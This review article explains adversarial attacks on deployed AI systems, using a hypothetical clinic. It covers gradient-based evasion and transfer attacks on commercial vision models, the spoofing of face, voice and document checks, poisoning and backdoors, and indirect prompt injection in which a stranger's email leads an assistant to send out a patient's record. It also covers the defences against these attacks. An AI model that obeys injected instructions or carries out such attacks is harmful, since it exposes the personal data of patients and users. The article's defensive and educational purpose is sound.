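# Adversarial inputs to deployed AI systems: types of attack and their consequences for personal data

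## What an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is data that someone deliberately crafts or falsifies and gives to a deployed AI system to make it act against the interests of the people who run or use it. For example, a few marks on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign, and a sentence hidden in an email can make an AI office assistant forward private mail to a stranger. The study of these attacks, and of attacks on a system's training, is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024.

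### From training to use

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as photos of moles with a dermatologist's diagnosis for each. A training program repeatedly compares the model's answers with the right ones, computes a measure of the error called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Nobody writes a rule for what a melanoma looks like. Large language models are trained in a similar way, but first to predict the next word in text from the internet. Developers then train them further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better.

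After training, developers put the model to use, usually with its parameters fixed. It takes in new data and produces a label, a score or some text. CNIL's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022), a guide from the French data-protection authority, warns that most models work well only on a limited portion of the data they may meet, generally data very like the training examples. Attackers look for inputs outside that portion, where models can give wrong outputs with high confidence.

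A hypothetical clinic runs three such systems. A classifier labels each skin photo that a patient uploads "harmless" or "suspicious" and gives a confidence score. A face check at login compares the picture from a patient's phone camera with one on file. An assistant built on a language model reads the clinic's mail, searches patient records and can send messages.

Data enter different AI systems by different routes. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, maps these routes: users, sensors and other outside systems, retrieved information, plugins, and continuous learning where the model has it. The clinic's classifier has one obvious route, the upload button, and the face check has the camera. The assistant has many more, because patients write to it, anyone can email the clinic, and it may open web pages or fetch documents to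 answer a question.

When a system fetches documents to answer questions, the person who supplies the input may never touch the system. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a French white paper by Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, describes the steps. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors close together. When somebody asks a question, the software converts it too, finds the passages with the nearest vectors, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model uses both to write its answer. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can therefore put text before the model, for example by sending the clinic a referral letter.

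### Four conditions and some awkward cases

An adversarial input is a crafted or false input given to a model in use, with the intent of causing an effect against the interest of the operator or the user. A genuine, unaltered photo of a patient counts as false if a stranger holds it up to the login camera. The intended harm does not have to occur, so a sticker meant to fool the camera is still an adversarial input if it fails.

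If a patient photographs a mole at night under a green lamp and the classifier returns "harmless", the mistake may be as dangerous as any an attacker could cause, but the photo is outside the definition because nobody intended the error. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and Campus Cyber and Hub France IA cover only intentional threats. However, intent can't be seen in the pixels, so an operator who has only the log will often be unable to tell an attack from a bad photo. CNIL treats deliberately perturbed images as a subset of noisy images, and even mentions images that someone has merely rotated or shifted under the heading of denial-of-service attacks.

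Ordinary data also change without an attacker. Patients buy phones with different cameras, or the clinic opens a branch in a town where people's skin is darker than in the training photos, and accuracy drops. Nobody crafted these inputs to cause errors, and the clinic needs new training data to correct them.

Attackers craft poisoned training data with ill intent, but the definition of an adversarial input excludes such data because they are planted before the model goes into use. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers attackers who alter data or labels to embed a weakness that may be hard to detect. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that the attacker later exploits with an adversarial input. CNIL gives the example of a malware detector that an attacker trains to pass any file containing a certain string of characters.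 The attacker can then get any malware past the deployed detector by including the string, and each such file is an adversarial input.

Vassilev and colleagues leave some attacks to conventional cybersecurity, such as a thief opening the clinic's records with a nurse's stolen password. This attack is also deliberate, harmful and aimed at a system in use. The input is arguably false too, since the thief poses as the nurse just as the stranger with the photo poses as the patient. But the photo goes to a trained model, which wrongly accepts it, while the password goes to ordinary login software, which works as designed. Attacks of this kind may well matter more in practice. CNIL observes that attackers concentrate on the weakest component, and that the model may not be the easiest target for someone who wants to steal personal data.

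### Tay

The hardest case is Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users steered it towards race and politics, and its messages turned racist and abusive. Microsoft shut it down after one day. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that it had produced more than 93,000 tweets by then. In *Fortune*, Ingram (2016) quoted the company's early explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

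Tay is often cited as a case of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call it the first real-world example, because Tay updated itself in real time from its conversations. CNIL also classifies it as an attack on training. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA use it to demonstrate their scoring method, which grades the ease of an attack from 1 to 3 on five criteria. The attack on Tay scores 3 for time, expertise and knowledge of the system, because it took little of each, and 2 for resources and access. The average is 2.6, which rounds up to 3, the highest grade.

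It is less clear how much Tay learned from the abuse. Users discovered that it would repeat a phrase on command, which requires no learning, and at least some of the worst tweets were echoes of this kind. Neff and Nagy study how people talked to and about the bot, and expressly do not try to explain how it went wrong. If most of the offensive tweets were echoes, the abuse was an adversarial input with an immediate effect. If Tay did retrain on the messages it received, each message was both an input and a training example.

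The messages to Tay count as adversarial inputs in both cases, because Tay was in use when they arrived and the people goading it wanted it to misbehave. The scenario that Campus Cyber and Hub France IA describe includes "malicious or risk-unaware users", but the definition covers only the malicious ones. It excludes somebody who swore at Tay out of habit, as it excludes the patient under the green lamp, even if the words were identical to a troll's.

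### What attackers want, know and can reach

Security engineers traditionally sort harms into loss of integrity, loss of availability and loss of confidentiality. At the clinic, integrity fails when the face check accepts an impostor. Availability fails when somebody sends the assistant inputs that take so much computation that it stalls, and confidentiality fails when a patient's record reaches a person with no right to it.

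CNIL distinguishes between attackers who want one particular wrong label, those who will accept any wrong label, and those who want the system to get everything wrong. Some attackers only want to lower the model's confidence, which helps them when a system acts only on scores above a threshold, as in fraud scoring.

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a goal, misuse, that has no counterpart in the traditional list. In misuse, a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. They also say "privacy" where a security engineer would say "confidentiality", and they include theft of the model under that heading. A "privacy attack" in this literature can therefore be an attack on a company's trade secrets that involves no individual's data.

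Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but none of the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker, who may be adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and adjust the attack to it.

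Black-box systems differ in how much their outputs reveal. CNIL notes that many attacks need the confidence score as well as the label, and that most antivirus products return only the label. The clinic's classifier shows patients both, which is more information than it needs to reveal.

Knowledge of a system and access to it do not always go together. The engineer who built the face check and has since left may know every detail of it but have no account to attack, while a fraudster standing in front of the camera may know nothing about it. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA grade access in three levels: an insider with administrator rights, an ordinary internal user, and the general public. The clinic's mailbox is open to the general public.

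According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may control the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. For generative systems they add resource control, which is the ability to alter a document or web page that the model will later read, as the writer of the referral letter can.

Attackers have constraints too. An attacker who alters malware to evade a detector must make sure it still runs, and one who targets a camera can usually change only what is in front of the lens. Many attacks need an unlimited number of queries. CNIL judges that tampering with training can be very effective but is hard to carry out, and that attacking a system in use through its input is much easier, though not necessarily powerful.

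### Two taxonomies, and an attack that fits only one

CNIL sorts attacks into three families and by whether they occur during training or production. Manipulation deceives a working system with a malicious input, infection corrupts the system through its training, and exfiltration steals data from it. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by timing and purpose, but they group the purposes by kind of harm and use separate schemes for predictive systems, which classify or score, and generative ones.

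| Attack | CNIL, 2022 | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an input so that the model gets it wrong (evasion) | Manipulation, in production | Integrity, at deployment |
| Sending inputs that exhaust the system | Manipulation, in production | Availability, at deployment |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Infection, in training | Mainly integrity or availability, in training; a backdoor also needs a trigger at deployment |
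| Working out training data or the model from its outputs | Exfiltration, at either stage | Privacy, at deployment |
| Prompt injection | No entry | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse, at deployment |

The two agree in substance on most of the table. The exception is the last row, prompt injection, in which a language model treats an attacker's text as instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. CNIL's guide, published in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, discusses language models only as systems that may leak their training data.

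The missing entry would cover an attack in which a stranger's email makes the clinic's assistant send out a patient's record. This attack belongs under manipulation because it takes place in production and works through a deceptive input. It also ends in stolen data, which would place it under exfiltration, but by exfiltration CNIL means the theft of training data and of the model's internals, and the record was in a database that the assistant could open.

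The underlying problem seems to be that "manipulation" and "infection" refer to methods, while "exfiltration" refers to a result. Mixing the two did little harm when deceiving a model gained the attacker little more than a wrong label. But when the model is an assistant that can read records and send messages, the same deception can have many different results.

Vassilev and colleagues deal with this by listing prompt injection under every goal it can serve, which makes their list repetitive. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that two of the NIST entries, "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs", describe identical attacks from different angles, and that model poisoning has three separate identifiers. The uncertainty persists in newer work by Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, which introduces prompt injection as a poisoning of the prompt data and classifies it as evasion some thirty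 pages later. Both classifications are understandable, because the injected text corrupts the material the model works from and reaches a model already in production.

Some attacks also don't fit neatly into the division by time. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes an attacker who gets a language model to store instructions in its memory, or who relies on the model rereading earlier messages in a thread. The assistant's behaviour changes lastingly, as it would after poisoned training, but without any training or change to its parameters. It seems cleaner to name an attack by its technique and state separately what it does to the system, as Kiribuchi and colleagues do with their eleven attack types.

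### Whose data, and who answers for them

Some of these attacks harm only a company, but others affect people's personal data and so fall under data-protection law, which in Europe is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. The clinic is a controller, and a cloud company that hosts the assistant for it is a processor as long as it acts only on the clinic's behalf.

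Much of the clinic's data is sensitive under the GDPR, a category that covers health data and biometric data used to identify someone, such as the face check's measurements. CNIL notes that information an AI system infers about a person is also personal data, so both a named patient's photo and the label "suspicious" on it are personal data.

CNIL also restates the three classic harms for this setting: someone sees personal data they should not see, the data are improperly changed, or the data disappear. Each can legally count as a personal data breach. The attacker may also be the person the data describe. For example, a patient who doctors a photo of his own mole to get a clean certificate for an insurer puts false health data into his own file.

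## Inputs that make a model misclassify

In an evasion attack, someone alters or fakes an input so that a model gives it the wrong class or score. Researchers have concentrated on attacks that change an ordinary image very slightly, because these are simple to describe mathematically. A stranger who holds a photograph of the account owner up to a login camera is also carrying out an evasion attack, but the mathematics is less useful there because a fake input can differ from a real one by any amount.

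### Small changes in the worst direction

Let x be an image, written as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its true label. The model is a function f that gets the original right, so f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a perturbation d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with size(d) ≤ e.

The number e, called the attacker's budget, limits the size of the change d. Researchers usually measure size by the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm). Image files typically store each value as one of 256 levels, so budgets appear as fractions such as 4/255 or 8/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range, which few people would notice. The other common measure is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a targeted attack the condition is stricter, because f(x + d) must equal one particular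 wrong label.

The budget limits how much an attacker can change the picture, so that the true label stays the same. Without this limit, an attacker could paint out the mole, and "harmless" would then be the correct label.

Changes too small to see can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose the clinic's classifier were a linear model that multiplied each of a photo's 10,000 pixels by a weight, added up the results, and answered "harmless" if the total was above zero. Suppose also that every weight was either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker could move each pixel by 0.02. Changing one pixel would then change the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. But if the attacker raised every pixel with a positive weight and lowered every pixel with a negative one, every change would raise the score, for a total of 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. A photo of a melanoma that had scored −1.0 would now score +1.0,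 and the classifier would answer "harmless".

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The aligned change therefore has a hundred times the effect of noise that looks much the same to a person. The gap widens with resolution because the aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random effect grows only with its square root. This is why a model can classify grainy photos well and still misclassify images that an attacker has altered.

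In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of weights to read off. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise with each pixel value. Training also relies on gradients, but it adjusts the parameters, while the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

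x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus sign of each gradient component. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. For the linear classifier above, no attack within the budget does better. In the paper's best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel changed a network's classification from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

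Since a real network curves, the gradient at the original image can mislead after a large step. The iterated form takes many small steps of size a and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + a · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y))).

The clip operation keeps every pixel within e of its original value. Attacks of this family, called projected gradient descent, are now the usual way to test a model. Vassilev and colleagues also describe universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most of the images an attacker adds them to. They trace the study of evasion, which predates deep learning, to 1988 and to work in 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters.

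### Attacks without the parameters

A patient who can only upload images to a clinic's page can't compute the gradient directly, because that requires the model's parameters. If the page displays a confidence score, the patient can estimate one entry of the gradient by uploading two copies of an image, one with a pixel slightly brightened and one with it slightly darkened, and comparing the scores. Doing this for 10,000 pixels would take 20,000 uploads, so practical methods change many pixels at once and estimate the gradient from the resulting scores.

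If the page displays only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original photo, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many takes the attacker little effort, but an operator who watches for hundreds of nearly identical uploads has a fair chance of noticing the attack.

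In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose parameters they have, and sends the finished image to the target without querying it first. This often works because models trained on the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

Transfer also works against commercial systems that describe pictures. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, took 100 pairs of photos and altered the first photo in each pair, by up to 16/255, so that a model would describe the second instead. They computed the changes on eight open image encoders, the components that turn a picture into vectors. To decide where to concentrate the changes, they covered parts of the image and recorded how an open model's answers shifted. The attack succeeded on 93% of the pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude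 Sonnet 4.6, without querying any of the three beforehand. When the researchers used 121 queries per image to study the target model itself, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

The researchers used a loose standard of success, counting a description if its similarity to a description of the target picture reached 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also chose three keywords in advance for each target picture, and in the version of the attack without queries, all three appeared in only 10% to 19% of cases. The attack reliably shifted descriptions towards the target picture but seldom produced a full description of it. This would be enough for an attacker who only wants a model to miss something, but often not for one who needs a specific false statement.

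Models differ considerably in how easily attacks fool them, so a success rate for one model is a poor guide to another. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports a test in which models had to judge whether a picture and a caption matched. One transferred attack fooled GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini about 69% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 47% and GPT-5 Nano 33%. Among small open models, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that targeted attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision at larger budgets.

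### Why the attacks work

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. Engineers build networks from components that are nearly linear over wide ranges because these are easy to train, so the arithmetic of the linear example applies to them too. To test this explanation, they moved an image step by step in the direction given by the sign method and plotted the score of each class. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers filled long, unbroken stretches of the path. If adversarial images were confined to rare, isolated regions of a highly nonlinear function, the wrong answers should have appeared and disappeared along the path.

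But a model's response can be nearly linear without being steep. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin and colleagues (2019) penalised models during training for responding either non-linearly or steeply to small changes in each image, and the resulting models were harder to fool. Steepness seems to be the more direct cause of misclassification, and near-linearity does not explain why a model learns to respond steeply to changes that people can't see.

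In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people do not perceive, and training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps. In their main experiment they used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes such as dogs, ships and lorries. They picked a new label at random for each training photo, perturbed the photo until an ordinary model gave it that label, and then filed it under the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looked badly mislabelled, with dogs under "cat" and ships under "frog".

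The researchers then trained a new model on only these photos and tested it on normal photos with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%, which suggests that the perturbations were not meaningless noise. In a stricter version, they gave every class the label of the next one, so that the visible content of each photo consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The model still got 43.7% right.

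This is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are just quirks of one network. The faint-pattern explanation also accounts for transfer, since two models that learn from similar photos will pick up many of the same faint patterns. It is compatible with near-linearity too. In the example of the 10,000 pixels, each weight of 0.01 could represent a real but weak clue, and the attacker fakes all the clues together.

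*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that were hardened against attack. The researchers found that the first layer had learned to suppress fine detail and pass on broad shapes. They found this by inspecting the layer's weights, so the result doesn't depend on the strength of their test attacks.

### Stickers, patches and glasses

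Someone who attacks a camera can't set pixel values directly. The viewing angle and light change, and the camera adds noise. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern d that works on average, by maximising the mean of L(f(T(x + d)), y) over many random transformations T, such as changes in rotation, distance and lighting. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

Physical attackers also tend not to hide their changes. A patch can alter a small area of the scene by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) printed a garish round sticker that, when placed next to a banana, made a classifier report a toaster. People can see the sticker but have no reason to think it matters.

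Eykholt and colleagues (2018) made the stop sign described at the start of the previous section by sticking black and white rectangles on a real sign. Their classifier gave it the wrong label the researchers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, the classifier received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Vassilev and colleagues note that object detectors are harder to fool because the attack has to work in many overlapping regions at different scales. Researchers later designed the ShapeShifter attack to do this.

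Face recognition was also an early target. Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed a pattern on the frames of a pair of glasses that made a face recognition system either fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. A person who doesn't want shops to track them could wear the same frames. A fraudster at the clinic would want the system to mistake them for someone else.

### False inputs to identity checks

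Most fraudsters who face an identity check can present someone else's face, so they don't need patterned glasses. The clinic's login uses two checks. A matching model converts the live picture and the picture on file into vectors and accepts the person if the vectors are close enough. A liveness check is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. A fraudster can show the camera a false face, replace the camera's feed, or interfere months earlier, when someone files the reference photo.

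In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet or a silicone mask. The software receives an unaltered recording of the fake, so the liveness check looks for signs of the fake itself, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, the glare of a screen or the wrong skin texture. Some systems ask the person to turn their head.

In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera by feeding a video into the software as if the camera had recorded it, for example through a program that imitates a camera or on a phone they have tampered with. Even a good detector of masks and printouts gives little protection, because the video has no paper edge or glare and a deepfake can turn its head on request. The operator needs to check where the video came from, for instance by using device attestation to verify the phone's camera and software.

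In 2021 Chinese media reported a prosecution in Shanghai over a profitable injection attack. Two people bought high-resolution portraits, animated the faces to nod and blink, and fed the videos to a tax service's face check from phones whose camera input they controlled. Their shell company issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan (about 76 million dollars at the time). MITRE's catalogue includes the case.

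Morphing attacks begin with a passport application. Software lines up the eyes, noses and mouths of two people and blends their faces into one, so that the vector of the blend lies between theirs and is close enough to both to match either person. One of them applies for a passport with the blended photo, and afterwards both can travel on it. A liveness check at the border gate finds nothing wrong, because a living person is standing in front of a working camera with a genuine passport. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! obtained a real German passport with a photo that blended one member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The main remedy is to have an official take the photo during the application.

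Voice and document checks have the same weak points. A telephone bank receives only the audio of a call, so a caller can play a synthetic voice as easily as speak. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in *Vice* that he had got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with an AI copy of his voice. The next year he reported in *404 Media* that he had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's document check with a realistic picture of a fake identity document, from a site that sold them for 15 dollars each. These were single trials by a reporter, so they show that the checks can fail but not how often.

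### How often the checks fail

A matching model's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. Neither rate measures how well the model resists fakes. A model with a very low false match rate will still accept a printed photo of the right patient, because the face matches.

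Liveness checks therefore have their own pair of error rates, defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of a given type that the check accepts as real people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people that it rejects as fakes. Operators can lower one by raising the other. Suppose that 10,000 patients and 20 impostors try to log in to the clinic in a month. With a BPCER of 1% and an APCER of 10%, the check turns away 100 patients and lets 2 impostors through to the matching stage. A stricter setting might stop both impostors but lock out 500 patients.

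Error rates can vary greatly with the type of fake. A system that stops every printed photo and no silicone masks has an average error rate of 50% across the two, but a fraudster who knows this will use only masks and succeed every time. A single error rate from a vendor is therefore of little use unless it is the rate for the most effective type of fake.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the largest public test of software that detects presentation attacks. NIST tested 82 programs from 45 developers on nine types of attack. Some programs detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine. The programs analysed ordinary pictures or video without asking the person to do anything, so systems that use special sensors or prompts may do better. The test did not cover injection attacks. The European technical specification for testing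 against those, CEN/TS 18099, dates only from 2024.

In 2025, NIST published detection rates for blended passport photos, with detectors set to raise a false alarm on 1% of genuine photos. Detectors trained on examples from the same blending software could catch up to 100% of the blends, but detection could fall well below 40% when the software was unfamiliar. Detectors that could also compare the suspect photo with a second, trustworthy photo of the traveller were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90% depending on the software. This gives border gates an advantage, because they have a live picture to compare.

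People try to fool deployed systems in large numbers. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verified identities for American state unemployment agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. The applicants wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me in a 2.5 million dollar scheme. The 80,000 figure includes only the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it does not show how many others succeeded. Whether an impostor's login is legally a personal data breach depends on what the impostor could then see.

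### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Some attacks, such as wearing a wig, require no mathematics, so some security researchers doubt that the mathematical attacks matter outside laboratories. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarizes the position of Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that monitor network traffic for intruders. An intruder lacks the model's parameters, cannot query it, and must keep the traffic working, so simple changes made blindly are far more practical.

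*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the published "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and finds recurring problems with them. In some, the attack would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would have a reason to attack it.

The best direct evidence comes from a commercial filter for phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of banks and other companies. The filter compares how pages look and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and none appeared to have used optimisation.

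However, the researchers looked only at pages that the filter had classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack would have made the filter misclassify the page with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it. The sample is therefore good evidence that crude methods are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies the malware scanner in Gmail, where a model first identifies each file's type and then sends the file to a matching specialist detector. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers fooled this model in 90% of cases, so that the file went to the wrong detector. They point out that a real attacker could search for such changes without computing gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. Google has since deployed a defence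 from the same study. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker who could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

The objection seems to describe most attacks so far correctly, so the clinic has good reason to spend money on detecting masks and injected video before it worries about invisible perturbations. But the objection gives weaker support for assuming that computed attacks will stay rare. Attackers use blurring because it works, and they may turn to computed attacks when it stops working. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy needed only open models to attack commercial ones.

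### Training on attacks

Defences against evasion have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and how Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen published defences. Many of these had only made the gradient hard to compute. That stopped the standard attacks, but inputs that the model misclassified still existed, and an adaptive attacker could find them by approximating the gradient.

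Adversarial training has held up better. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers to the attacks. As a formula, training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over d, with size(d) ≤ e, of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of this section, and the outer part is ordinary training. For each batch of photos, the program runs a few steps of the iterated attack on the current model, computes the loss on the altered photos with their correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The clinic's classifier would be trained on photos of melanomas altered to be classified as harmless.

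The inner attack greatly increases the computation needed for training. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual increase at five to ten times for a model like CLIP. Hardened models also tend to be less accurate on normal images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, this is to be expected, because the training stops the model from using faint clues that are fragile but informative. Hardening may also change how much a model reveals about the people in its training data.

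The protection depends on the attack's budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the image. Wang and colleagues tried to make image-reading chatbots output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice. Against one chatbot with a hardened image encoder, every attempt failed at 4/255, the budget used in its training, but 65% succeeded at 16/255. Against the researchers' own most heavily trained model, 3.3% of attempts succeeded at 16/255.

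### Guarantees from noise

Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, so a model that withstands every attack its developers tried may still fail against the next one. Randomized smoothing provides a proof that the model's prediction will not change under perturbations up to a certain length in the L2 norm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

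The method takes any classifier and adds random noise to the photo many times over. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The classifier labels every noisy copy, and the system returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. Then no perturbation shorter than

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the system's answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which gives the share of the curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ runs it backwards, from the share to the point. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

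The guarantee holds because a small shift of the photo moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the copies with the winning label all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the photo straight towards it. A move of length r then lowers the winning label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). The label keeps its majority, a share above one half, as long as r is less than s × Φ⁻¹(p). If p is one half or less, the formula gives no positive radius and the system should decline to certify the photo.

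No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious lower bound for p, with a 0.1% chance of error. The guarantee is therefore statistical and slow to obtain. A larger s widens the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image under the noise, and it will soon fail to recognise a mole in a photo as s increases.

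A radius of 0.64 is small for a photo. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. Changing each value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1, nearly ten times the radius. A perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over the photo changes each value by less than half of one brightness level.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photo. Carlini and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Formal verification, which proves properties of a network by logical analysis, can also give guarantees, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it scales poorly to large networks.

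### The best scores in 2026

Researchers compare hardened models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when somebody attacks every image within the budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. The set contains four attacks (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). One of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it helps to expose defences that work only by hiding the model's gradients. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks when these produce lower scores.

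In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard to measure how much ordinary accuracy they lost in becoming robust. The newest model dated from 2024. The table gives the top scores from that review and adds results for vision-language models, which handle images and text together.

| Test | Budget | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy | Source |
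|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, CLIP model hardened from scratch | 4/255 | 74.8% | 60.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Questions about pictures (VQAv2), hardened chatbot | 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | Wang and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on normal images than the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the gap is 12.2 points. Ordinary models often have better designs, which explains part of the gap. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, hardening lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

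The best published ImageNet score is higher than the leaderboard record. In 2024 some of the researchers behind *Double Visual Defense* reported about 71% at the same budget for AdvXL, a family of much larger models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses these models as ready-made image encoders for chatbots. On CIFAR-10 the highest achievable score may be below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) estimated that people would also score only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the attacks at 8/255 change what the tiny picture shows.

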